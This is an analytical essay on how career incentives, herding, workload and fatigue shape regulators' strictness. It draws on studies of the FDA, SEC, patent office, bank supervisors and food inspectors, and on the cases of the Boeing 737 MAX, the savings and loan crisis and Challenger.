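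Officials can also protect their reputations by agreeing with everyone else. In 1990, David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published a model of investment managers in which able managers tend to see the same truth and less able ones see noise. Agreeing with colleagues therefore makes a manager look able, and a mistake hurts his reputation less if everybody made it. As a result, a manager may follow the others even when his private evidence suggests they are wrong. Such *herding* makes an agency too cautious if the first people to speak are cautious, and deferential to the firm if they trust it.

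People also copy each other for reasons unrelated to their careers. Suppose each member of a panel is right 70% of the time, and two members have already voted to approve a drug based on independent evidence. A third member whose own evidence points to refusal should still think there is a 70% chance that approval is right, because one of the earlier votes cancels that evidence and the other remains. Copying is reasonable for the third member, but it deprives the panel of that member's evidence. It is hard to tell from a record of votes whether someone copied for this reason or to protect a reputation.

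Some of the best evidence on copying comes from the FDA's advisory committees, panels of outside experts who vote on difficult applications. Members voted aloud, one after another, until 2007, and have voted simultaneously since then. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change to estimate how members would have voted without seeing earlier votes. About half were willing to go against their own assessment if previous votes favored the other side. Only 9% of the votes cast in sequence were herd votes, because members often agreed with their predecessors anyway.

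*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, which covers 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, offers a different explanation. Unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26% after the voting method changed, but most of the drop was associated with broader discussion before the vote. When members could no longer hear others' votes and reasons before casting their own, they asked each other more questions and shared speaking time more equally. Once the analysis controlled for the range of topics discussed, the voting method had no statistically clear effect of its own. Committees also recommended slightly more drugs under the new method, yet a smaller proportion of those drugs later left the market or received a boxed warning. Better discussion seems to have reduced wrongful approvals without making the committees stricter. But every committee changed its voting method at about the same time,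 so other changes at the FDA could account for part of the improvement.

Findings from medical device panels fit simple copying less well. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examined meetings of the heart device panel between 1997 and 2005 and found that people who spoke or voted later were more likely to be in the minority. The analysis excluded meetings where nobody dissented, which is where copying would have been most complete. Speaking late was also associated with dissent when members voted simultaneously, which suggests that the order of discussion matters as well as the order of votes.

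*Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) found that experienced panel members were more likely to vote against the majority. Holmström's argument that career incentives fade over time could explain this, because one unpopular vote does little to an established reputation. But experienced members may also just be more confident in their own reading of the data.

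## What inspectors' careers do to their strictness and effort

Leaver inferred what utility commissioners wanted from the length of their terms, without seeing where any of them worked next. Other researchers have followed officials from one job to another, or compared the same official's decisions before and after a promotion, or early and late in a working day. They have studied the effects of hoping for a job in the regulated industry, hoping for promotion, and lacking time. Most of this evidence comes from patents and finance, where it is easier to find out who made a decision and what happened to them afterwards.

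### Going easy on a future employer, or showing off

An official who may later work for a regulated firm could try to win its favour by being lenient. Economists call this the *rent-seeking hypothesis*. It makes sense if firms hire former officials for their contacts, or as a reward for past help. But if firms hire them for their expertise, an ambitious official should learn the rules thoroughly and enforce them strictly. This is the *human capital hypothesis*, which goes back to a 1995 model by Yeon-Koo Che. David Salant added in the same year that toughness can show firms that an official is competent, even if the job teaches no skills they would pay for. On this view, an agency can benefit from the revolving door even though it loses some of its best people, because they work harder before they leave.

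The rent-seeking hypothesis predicts that officials who leave for industry were softer than their colleagues before they left, while the human capital hypothesis predicts that they were tougher. Both predict the largest difference where the officials' experience was worth most to the new employer.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets, is a good place to test this because court dockets name its lawyers. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 31% had left for private law firms. The researchers measured aggressive enforcement by how much money the SEC collected, whether there were parallel criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. They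 didn't consider whether the SEC won, since 93% of cases settled.

Lawyers who left for law firms had collected more money than their colleagues in cases that involved money, but did not differ from them on the other two measures. The results were clearer for those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. For each additional case in the sample that the new employer had defended, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely and charges against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely. This fits the human capital hypothesis. On some measures, however, lawyers who went to these firms were more lenient if they worked in Washington, near the SEC's senior officials, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff. In both situations, contacts might be worth more than skill.

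Talented lawyers might win bigger penalties and also get better job offers, without the offers affecting how they worked. deHaan and colleagues reply that toughness was linked only to moves to specialist firms, whereas talent should show up in everyone who left for a good job. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, since specialist firms may be the best at spotting talented SEC lawyers. The measure of incentives is also indirect, because it is based on where lawyers eventually went, which they may not have known while they were working on a case. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, discusses this measure as one of the study's two key elements.

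A more serious gap is that the SEC doesn't release data on people it investigated but did not charge. The easiest way to please a future employer would be to drop the case before anyone outside heard about it. The researchers reasoned that cases with heavy press coverage are hard to drop, so any favours in them would have to be milder charges. They looked for this indirect evidence and found no difference. But the study covers only what lawyers did once the SEC had decided to sue. Five years later, Cox and Thomas (2019) still judged the research on the SEC's revolving door inconclusive in *Revolving Elites*.

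### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

The best evidence for leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Examiners there decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many leave after a few years for law firms that file patent applications. The names of the examiner and the law firm appear on the cover sheet of each letter the office sends about an application. After two years an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000. A supervisor has to approve a junior examiner's decisions but usually has little time to check them.

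Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. They describe an examiner's treatment of a firm with two equations:

y = θx + η + ε

x = λℓ + κη + ν

Here y is how much protection the examiner grants the firm, and x is how much the examiner wants to work there. If θ is above zero, wanting the job makes the examiner more generous. The difficulty is η, the protection that the examiner honestly thinks the firm deserves. An examiner who sees excellent applications from a firm may approve them and also decide that it would be a good place to work. In that case κ is positive, and generosity and job moves will go together even if θ is zero. (ε and ν stand for everything else that affects the two quantities.)

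Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners who left for law firms had granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents (8.5 to 11.9 percentage points) to the firm that later hired them. The higher figure comes from a simple comparison of firms, and the lower from comparing how the same examiner treated different firms, adjusted for each firm's usual success rate. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical field, so examiners could not have picked easy applications from firms they liked.

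They dealt with η by using location, which is ℓ in the second equation. People care a great deal about where they work, but a firm's address is no reason to think its inventions are better. Examiners were also more generous to firms that never hired them but were in the same postal district as their future employer, by about 5 percentage points in the strictest comparison. They were also more generous to firms near the university they had attended, and they often ended up working in that area. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference. The effect was larger when law firms were hiring, and these firms hired three times as many examiners in good years such as 2005 as in bad ones such as 2009.

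Each of these results has some other possible explanation, but it is hard to think of one that covers them all. The patents granted to an examiner's future employer also seem to have been worse. They later received 21% to 27% fewer citations from other patents, which is what one would expect if the examiner had applied a lower standard. Examiners could produce the same results without a corrupt bargain, just by trying not to annoy firms that might hire them.

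The patent results don't necessarily contradict the SEC ones. deHaan and colleagues mostly measured how tough departing lawyers were in general, while Tabakovic and Wollmann measured favours to particular firms, and a generally tough official could still favour some firms. The employers probably also want different things. A firm that files patents gains directly when an examiner approves them, while a firm that defends clients against the SEC needs people who know how the SEC builds a case, and gets more clients when the SEC is aggressive. So the direction of the bias likely depends on whether the future employer profits from the official's leniency or only from their knowledge. A manufacturer with a product under review is more like the patent firm in this respect.

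### Bank regulators and drug reviewers

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators and counted moves into and out of those agencies. More people left for the private sector when enforcement was harsh, whereas fewer should have left if banks reward leniency with jobs. More people also joined the agencies at those times, and that increase was larger.

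Lucca and colleagues prefer an explanation they call *regulatory schooling*, in which regulators have reason to favour complicated rules because knowing them is worth money in the private sector. The resulting harm would be needless complexity rather than excessive caution or deference. But the pattern they found would also appear if harsh enforcement made banks hire more compliance staff, regardless of how individual regulators had behaved. They admit that their test is naive and can't rule out favours in individual cases. Their data are more informative about turnover. About 88% of those who became regulators in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later, and the most educated left soonest.

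There are counts of drug reviewers' job moves, but no comparable data on their decisions. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, two physicians in Oregon, tracked 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. According to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*, 26 of them left the agency and 15 of those later worked or consulted for the drug industry, which is 27% of all the reviewers and more than half of those who left. The true number may be higher because, according to The Hospitalist, Bien and Prasad could not trace everyone's next job.

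They found no impropriety. In The Scientist's *Q&A*, Prasad worried that the prospect of an industry job may make a reviewer "more likely to want to be agreeable". Testing that would require comparing how these 15 reviewers and their colleagues treated the companies that later hired the 15, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did for patents. Cancer reviewers may also be atypical. Kaestner and Prasad (2017), in *The availability of jobs in the biopharmaceutical industry is 45-fold greater*, found 45 times as many advertisements for industry jobs in medical journals for cancer and blood specialists as in those for other medical specialties. If Prasad is right, the prospect of an industry job pushes a drug reviewer toward approval, while the fear of a congressional hearing pushes the other way. The two pressures could partly cancel out, and the reviewer might end up near the right threshold by accident.

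Former officials can influence serving inspectors. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) found that Chinese companies with a former top official among their senior executives had higher worker death rates and few, if any, safety inspections. After a fatal accident, these companies lost market value and the connected executives tended to leave. The connections seem to have helped companies avoid safety measures, but not to have protected them after an accident. Fisman and Wang call this evidence suggestive. It concerns favours to a former official and doesn't show that serving inspectors were hoping for jobs themselves.

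### Cooling-off rules

Governments usually respond to the revolving door with a *cooling-off* period, which limits what former officials can do for a time. Former SEC staff may not appear before the agency on any matter in which they were personally and substantially involved. For two years they must also file a statement when they appear on other matters. Senior officials may not appear before the SEC at all for one year. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, the watchdog group POGO pointed out in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* that he could still give his new colleagues "behind-the-scenes" advice during the one-year ban.

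This gap may be less of a flaw than it looks. Contacts inside an agency lose value as colleagues move on, while knowledge of its rules lasts longer. A temporary ban on contacting former colleagues therefore mainly reduces the value of being well liked, and officials still have a reason to become good at the work. Banning industry jobs altogether would remove both incentives. DeHaan and colleagues point out that the agency would then have to pay more or accept weaker recruits.

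A ban on contact would do little about the patent examiners, however, because their future work consists of dealing with the patent office. Making examiners step aside from a firm's applications once they had applied for a job there wouldn't be enough either, because they were also lenient to firms that never hired them. Even so, Tabakovic and Wollmann do not recommend restrictions based on their results. The hope of a law firm job may bias examiners but also make them work much harder, and Tabakovic and Wollmann can't tell from their data which effect matters more.

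### Promotion inside the agency

Promotion gives officials a reason to work hard without involving the regulated firms. It could also lead them to concentrate on whatever their superiors measure. Kalmenovitz (2019), in *Incentivizing Financial Regulators*, studied both possibilities at the SEC, using records on 1,914 enforcement lawyers and 3,178 civil actions from 2002 to 2017. He treated promotion as a *tournament*, in which colleagues compete for a prize, here the pay rise a lawyer can expect from moving up a grade.

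Lawyers with more cases were promoted faster, so competition for promotion rewarded enforcement. Lawyers with more to gain from promotion also filed more cases, even compared with colleagues of the same grade in the same office and year. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the incentive raised a lawyer's chance of taking part in enforcement by 11 percentage points, or 16% of the average. The response was fairly large for a modest prize, which averaged 23% of salary, compared with 349% for chief executives competing in private companies.

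Lawyers who stand to gain a large raise from promotion might differ from others in ways that the records don't show. Kalmenovitz therefore used a pay change in 2002, when the SEC moved its staff to a new scale and rounded each salary up to the nearest step. If there were steps at $100,000 and $103,000, and the next grade paid $120,000, a lawyer on $99,900 would go up to $100,000 and could still gain 20% from promotion. A colleague on $100,100 would go up to $103,000 and could gain only 16.5%. This difference in potential gains has nothing to do with ability. Among the small group of lawyers whom the change affected, those left with more to gain from promotion again did more enforcement.

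Kalmenovitz found that stronger incentives led to more cases that were complex or alleged serious fraud, which is the opposite of what we would see if ambitious lawyers filed easy cases to increase their numbers. But the agency as a whole may have gained less than these figures imply. Drexel LeBow's *Incentivizing Financial Regulators*, a business school's summary of the published article, adds that the incentives also affected how the SEC divided cases among its lawyers. If ambitious lawyers took cases that colleagues would otherwise have handled, part of the effect is just cases moving between lawyers. We also can't tell from the study whether the extra enforcement was good for the public. Just as the SEC gets more cases when it promotes people who bring them, an inspectorate that promoted people for completing reviews on time could expect quicker reviews, and perhaps a higher approval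 threshold.

Rewards for performance can also drive people out of the agency. Between 1981 and 2006, nine American financial regulators replaced largely automatic pay rises with rises based on merit. In *Escaping Pay-for-Performance*, Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz (2025) followed about 30,000 of their employees and compared agencies that had made the change with agencies that had not yet made it. Voluntary departures rose by between 43% and 57%. The employees who stayed worked harder, but the most able tended to leave for better opportunities in the private sector. An agency that uses pay to motivate its staff may therefore get more effort from less able people. In Leaver's model, it was the less able officials who gave in to the fear of exposure.

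Promotion is a riskier incentive when officials report the numbers they are judged on. In 2004 China began giving each province annual ceilings for accidental deaths, and officials whose province exceeded a ceiling could lose their chance of promotion. A province with a ceiling of 1,000 deaths that is heading for 1,010 can meet it by preventing ten deaths or by leaving ten unreported. Nobody can control accidents to within a few deaths, so if officials were only making workplaces and roads safer, some provinces should have finished slightly above their ceilings and others slightly below. In a study separate from their work on company connections, Fisman and Wang found a sharp break at the ceiling, with provinces reporting totals just under it far more often than just over. It is more likely that officials adjusted the figures than that so many provinces were careful or lucky. The programme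 may also have saved lives, but its own statistics are poor evidence of whether it did.

### What a shortage of time does

An overworked official may approve too much or too little, depending on which decision takes less work. American law presumes that a patent application is valid, so an examiner who can't explain what is wrong with it has to grant it. A refusal may require hours of searching through earlier inventions, so a lack of time should lead to more patents.

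Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, tested this using promotions at the patent office, each of which cuts the time an examiner is expected to spend on an application by 10% to 15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 to 23.4 hours at GS-14. For compound tools, one of the simplest, it falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

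Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions in data on 1.4 million applications. As their time shrank, examiners searched less, made fewer of the objections that take longest to prepare, and granted more patents. Moving from GS-7 to GS-14 raised an examiner's grant rate by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points, after allowing for years of experience. The additional patents were apparently weaker, since their owners renewed them less often and later patents cited them less.

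The last two promotions also let examiners sign off on more of their own work, so less supervision might explain part of the increase there. The earlier promotions cut examiners' time without changing how closely superiors checked them, which helps to separate the effect of time from that of supervision. Experience is an unlikely explanation because promotions don't follow a fixed timetable, and in some of the analyses examiners became stricter with each year of service until a promotion made them more lenient again. The claim that the extra patents were invalid is the weakest. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually get the answer right, but they had no independent check on individual decisions.

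The shortage of time seems to have affected many more patents than the revolving door did. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office's overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points if every examiner had as much time per application as those at GS-7. In Tabakovic and Wollmann's data, examiners who later left for law firms handled only 7% of applications. Their grant rate across all applicants was about 4.5 points higher than other examiners', which adds about 0.3 points to the office's overall rate. Their extra leniency toward the firms that later hired them adds even less, because fewer than 200 of the million applications went to an examiner whom the filing firm later hired. The comparison understates the effect of hoping for a law-firm job if many examiners wanted to leave and never did, but the difference is very large.

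Patent law presumes that an applicant is entitled to a patent unless the examiner shows otherwise, so examiners who are short of time tend to grant more patents. Where the law presumes the opposite, as it does for new drugs, a lack of time should delay approvals, as it did when the FDA was short of drug reviewers. A rushed food inspector is more like a rushed patent examiner, because closing a plant or restaurant takes more work than leaving it open.

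### Food inspectors at the end of the day

In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) used thousands of food safety inspections to test whether inspectors' schedules affect what they find. Most of the inspections were the first or second of an inspector's day. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* reports that inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection that day. At that rate, the fourth restaurant of the day would get about 9% fewer citations than if it had been first. Inspections that might keep the inspector past the end of the shift produced 5.1% fewer citations.

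Restaurants inspected late in the day got more benefit of the doubt because looking for violations and writing them up is tiring, and presumably not because these inspectors wanted to help anyone. The inspection is still weaker, and it affects diners just as it would if the inspector had wanted to please the owner.

The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, also reports that inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place with a worse record or one that was getting worse. This effect, which is unrelated to the next restaurant's own conditions, makes inspectors stricter after a bad kitchen and more lenient after a good one, whereas fatigue consistently makes them more lenient. An inspectorate whose standard varies like this will make more of both kinds of mistake than one that applies the same average standard consistently.

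The effects are small for any one restaurant, but Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors' schedules could end many violations* (2018) reports that better schedules could prevent 19 million illnesses and nearly 51,000 hospital stays a year in the United States. This is hard to believe, because changing the order of inspections would have to prevent about 40% of all foodborne illnesses. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has long estimated that there are around 48 million a year from all sources, including food prepared at home. The finding that tired inspectors record fewer violations is much better supported than this estimate of the illness that missed violations cause.

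### The same bank under two supervisors

American bank supervision allows a comparison of two agencies that apply the same rules to the same bank, whereas the studies of time and fatigue compare the same official under different conditions. Under a 1994 law, state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months. Examiners rate a bank's capital, management and other aspects of its health from 1 (best) to 5. Because the schedule is fixed in advance, federal examiners are no more likely to arrive when a bank is in trouble than at other times.

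*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed this by upgrading more often. The study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. The gap was largest in the rating for management, which leaves the most room for judgement. Banks also appeared to tidy up their accounts as a federal examination approached, so the true gap in strictness may be larger than the ratings imply. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) also uses the rotation to study strictness in the 2008 financial crisis, since a bank that had a tough examiner early on was likely to get more scrutiny for the rest of the crisis.

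Agarwal and colleagues looked for reasons the states were more lenient. Local unemployment had the largest effect, which suggests that state supervisors worried about the damage a downgrade might do to the local economy. State agencies with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient. The researchers found no support for the revolving door as an explanation. Lucca and colleagues even cite a finding that state regulators were more likely to leave for the private sector if they had given harsher ratings.

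A state supervisor who worries about local jobs may be taking account of a real harm that a federal one ignores, so the federal threshold could be the wrong one. Agarwal and colleagues argue against this. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and the government got less when it sold the assets of failed banks there. Individual banks were also more likely to fail if their state and federal ratings had been further apart. This is good evidence that the states acted too late, but it isn't conclusive, because the study doesn't put a value on the lending and jobs that leniency may have preserved in the meantime.

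### Evidence about safety and evidence from elsewhere

Only the study of food inspectors and the two on China measure the outcomes of safety enforcement. Bien and Prasad studied people who reviewed drugs for safety, but tracked only where they went to work. The other studies cover patents, securities and banking, where mistakes cost money but rarely kill anyone. A patent examiner who favours a future employer has little to fear if the patent turns out to be worthless. An inspector who does the same for an aircraft maker or a food company risks being blamed for deaths, which should make such favours rarer, at least where the harm would be easy to trace.

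The effect of workload is the safest to generalize to safety agencies, because it appears in both patent examination and restaurant inspections and depends on how tired or rushed people are rather than on their career goals. The effect of industry jobs is harder to generalize, since even the evidence from other fields is mixed. To apply it to a safety agency, one would first need to know who hires the agency's former staff and whether those employers would have gained from a favourable decision.

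## Safety agencies that were too lenient

Public safety bodies can be too lenient, although critics who generalise from the FDA often treat excessive caution as their natural condition. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept the Boeing 737 MAX in service after a crash that killed 189 people. American supervisors in the 1980s let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open, and NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after engineers had warned against it. These three failures are enough to refute the claim that all agencies are too cautious, but they can't show how often agencies are too lenient. People remember them because they ended in disaster, and a list chosen that way would leave out an aircraft that the FAA wrongly grounded.

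### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA lets some manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf. Boeing had this arrangement when it developed the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. The more closely the new aircraft resembled the old one, the less airlines would have to spend on retraining pilots. Larger engines made the MAX less stable in some situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In 2016 the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

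Four years earlier, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). FAA guidance assumed a reaction within four seconds. Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA about the test. The report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, harshly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA and lists production pressure among the causes of the crashes.

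*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, is more restrained but supports the main criticism. The FAA followed its established process but did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The auditors also found that Boeing's certification staff were not independent enough. The original approval therefore looks more like weak inspection than a lenient threshold, since FAA officials could not weigh a hazard they didn't understand.

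On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor had triggered its MCAS software more than 20 times. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency order on how pilots should respond to such a failure, but it had deleted the draft's only mention of MCAS. On 3 December, FAA staff estimated that without a software fix, the fleet could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its life, killing over 2,900 people. They expected a fix by July 2019, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying.

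The estimate covered 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, so it amounts to about one crash per 10,000 aircraft-years. The few hundred MAXs in service between December and July would fly roughly 200 aircraft-years, which put the chance of a crash before the fix at only about 2%. At about 190 deaths per crash, the expected toll was about four deaths. An official who believed these numbers could have concluded in good faith that grounding the fleet was not justified.

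However, the estimate assumed that only one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond properly. Investigators already knew of two flights on which MCAS had misfired, both by the same aircraft on consecutive days. The first crew recovered with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and the second crashed. If half of all crews failed, the risk would be 50 times higher, and the FAA should have expected about one more crash before July. Two flights are a tiny sample, but they were a strong reason to doubt the assumed failure rate. By keeping it, the FAA trusted Boeing's design more than the evidence warranted.

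An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Within two days, China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the aircraft. On the evening of 12 March, the FAA's acting head said the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The FAA grounded it the next afternoon, after new satellite data and evidence from the crash site showed similarities with the Lion Air flight. The earlier groundings are the best evidence in the case that the FAA's threshold was unusually lenient, because the other regulators didn't have better data. The comparison is imperfect because some of them may have copied each other, and few had a large manufacturer of their own to worry about.

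Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, had described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress in February as a "one-off". Bahrami had worked for McDonnell Douglas, which later merged with Boeing, then for the FAA, then for a trade group that represents Boeing, before returning to the FAA in 2017. The committee presented no evidence that he had done Boeing a favour, though critics of the revolving door object to careers like his. He had no part in certifying the MAX, and told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the December estimate. Being wrong about the MAX did not quickly end his career. He still held the post 18 months after the grounding and retired in 2021.

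### Insolvent savings institutions

Savings and loan associations took deposits and lent the money as long-term mortgages, mostly at fixed rates. When interest rates soared around 1980, many had to pay depositors more than they earned from borrowers, and their debts soon exceeded their assets. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which supervised them and ran the fund that insured their deposits, lowered the capital they had to hold and let them use accounting methods that made them look healthier.

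The economist Edward Kane, who called the insolvent institutions "zombies", attributed the delay to the incentives of officials and politicians. Closing a zombie meant paying its depositors immediately, from a fund that was running out of money. Leaving it open would cost more, but probably during somebody else's term of office.

To see why the cost grows, suppose an institution has assets of $95 million and insured deposits of $100 million. Closing it costs the insurance fund $5 million. If it stays open, its owners have nothing left to lose, so they may put everything into a property development that is equally likely to turn the assets into $115 million or $55 million. The investment loses money on average, leaving assets of $85 million. But the owners keep $15 million if it succeeds, while the fund pays $45 million if it fails, or $22.5 million on average. An official who waits therefore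 more than quadruples the fund's expected cost, but half the time nobody will ever learn that there was a problem.

In 1993, Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor published a model in which a supervisor waits too long to close a troubled bank, even without an empty fund or a bribe. The supervisor monitors the risks that banks take, and outsiders don't know how good the supervisor is at it. When the supervisor closes a bank, they learn that it got into trouble under that supervisor. Suppose, for illustration, that banks get into serious trouble 10% of the time under able supervisors and 30% of the time under less able ones, and that the two types are equally common. After a closure, outsiders put the chance that the supervisor is able at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%.

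Suppose that half of all troubled banks recover if the supervisor does nothing, and that outsiders know every supervisor waits. A failure still lowers the supervisor's perceived ability to 25%, but a bank that survives raises it to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%. A supervisor with a troubled bank can therefore expect 39% on average from waiting, compared with 25% from closing it immediately, even though outsiders expect the supervisor to wait. Closing the bank is itself evidence against the supervisor, so the incentive to wait doesn't depend on a firm exposing the official's mistake, as it does in Leaver's minimal squawk model.

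Boot and Thakor's argument could also apply to the FAA as an institution, since grounding the MAX in December 2018 would have raised the question of why it had certified the aircraft. In February 2019, a draft FAA review found that Boeing had complied with the rules on MCAS. Bahrami was away from the agency during most of the certification, so the argument doesn't fit him personally.

The best-known savings and loan failure, that of Lincoln Savings in California, had more ordinary political causes. In April 1987, five senators who had received contributions from Charles Keating, whose company owned Lincoln, met the Bank Board's chairman, Edwin Gray, and its San Francisco examiners. The examiners saw the dangers at Lincoln and recommended later that year that the government take it over. Gray, who had pressed for tighter supervision for years, left when his term ended in June. His successor,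 Danny Wall, moved the case to Washington, and Lincoln stayed open until 1989. Its failure cost taxpayers more than $2 billion. Congress abolished the Bank Board that August, and in December Wall resigned from the agency that replaced it.

The supervisors' leniency was partly defensible. Interest rates fell after 1982, which rescued some institutions, and the Bank Board could not pay off depositors with money that Congress had not given it. But waiting was risky and proved expensive, as the crisis eventually cost an estimated $180 billion, or 3.2 percent of GDP.

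### NASA before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew, because a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers at NASA and the contractor, Morton Thiokol, failed to recognise the problem with the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a risk of flying. Thiokol's engineers had been discussing the joint's rubber seals for years. The night before the launch, they warned that the cold might stop the seals from working, but company executives and project managers at NASA's Marshall centre rejected a delay.

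No safety staff took part in that discussion. NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and, the Presidential Commission noted, had a staff of 20 at headquarters. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality.

Early work on organisational reliability, by the political scientist Martin Landau, concerned the value of redundancy, or having more than one person or system do the same job. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended this work to cover both kinds of mistake and applied it to NASA before and after the accident. Redundancy can reduce either mistake, depending on how an agency arranges its checks. In a *serial* arrangement, every checker must approve before a launch goes ahead. In a *parallel* one, approval from any of them is enough. Suppose each checker independently approves 10% of unsafe launches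 and stops 10% of safe ones:

| Checks | Unsafe launches approved | Safe launches stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Three, all must approve (serial) | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Three, any one can approve (parallel) | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Three, two must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Serial checks prevent disasters but cause delays, so the right number depends on how bad a delay is. Suppose one launch in 20 would be unsafe, and losing a shuttle is 100 times as bad as a needless delay. Adding a second serial check cuts the share of unsafe launches approved from 10% to 1%, which prevents harm equal to 0.05 × 0.09 × 100 = 0.45 needless delays per launch on average. It also raises the share of safe launches stopped from 10% to 19%, which adds 0.95 × 0.09, or about 0.09, needless delays per launch. The second check is well worth having, but it would not be if a delay were more than about five times as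 bad as assumed here.

Budget and schedule pressure had made delays more damaging to NASA. The agency had promised that the shuttle would provide cheap, regular transport. It flew nine missions in 1985 and aimed to fly 24 a year by 1990. Each postponement disrupted later missions and disappointed customers, and the tight budget made spending on safety staff harder to defend. Late satellite launches also harm the public, but probably much less than missing a target harmed managers whose programme's funding depended on it.

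The percentages in the table also hold only if the checkers are independent. Both Marshall and its contractor, Thiokol, approved Challenger's launch, but Thiokol's executives had overruled their own engineers, and Marshall's managers had made clear that they did not want a delay. Similarly, the FAA's check on MCAS relied largely on Boeing's analysis. A second check adds little protection if the second checker relies on the first one's judgement or wants to please them.

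Officials at Marshall suffered more than those at the FAA. Marshall's director and the manager of its booster project both retired within months of the accident.

### What made leniency attractive

In all three cases the product was already in use, so stopping it would have caused immediate trouble for people who knew whom to blame. Airlines had sold tickets for the MAX, Lincoln's owner had friends in the Senate, and NASA had a launch schedule to keep. The harm from carrying on was uncertain, and in the savings and loan case it was also years away. Patients waiting for a new drug, by contrast, often don't know it exists. In the threshold formula, the chance of blame for a wrongful delay was therefore much higher in these cases than it usually was for a drug reviewer.

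Officials get blamed for plane crashes, so it is less obvious why the fear of one did not outweigh this. One reason is that a regulator can lose a job only once. Suppose grounding a fleet causes a regulator a tenth as much trouble as losing the job, and another crash would certainly get the regulator fired. A regulator who cares only about their career will ground the fleet when the chance of a crash exceeds 10%. If a crash is 100 times as bad for the public as a grounding, the public would want the fleet grounded when the chance exceeds 1%. When the chance is between 1% and 10%, the regulator is too lenient, even though blame for a crash is certain.

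These conditions make leniency more likely but not inevitable. In January 2013, the FAA grounded Boeing's 787 Dreamliner after two battery failures that killed nobody. The aircraft was already in service, Boeing was the manufacturer, and Bahrami was running the FAA directorate for large aircraft. Only about 50 Dreamliners were flying, so grounding them was much less disruptive than grounding the MAX would have been. It was also hard to blame pilots for a burning battery, whereas FAA officials continued to believe that a competent crew could handle an MCAS failure.

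### Whether strictness after a disaster lasts

The MAX was grounded for 20 months (Shepardson, 2021, *US audit report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of Boeing 737 MAX*). In 2019 FAA inspectors took over the final safety check on each new MAX from Boeing. In late 2020 Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees could act on the agency's behalf and barred Boeing from putting undue pressure on them. After a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited production to 38 aircraft a month. In September 2025 it began to let Boeing do some of the final checks again, and the next month it raised the limit to 42.

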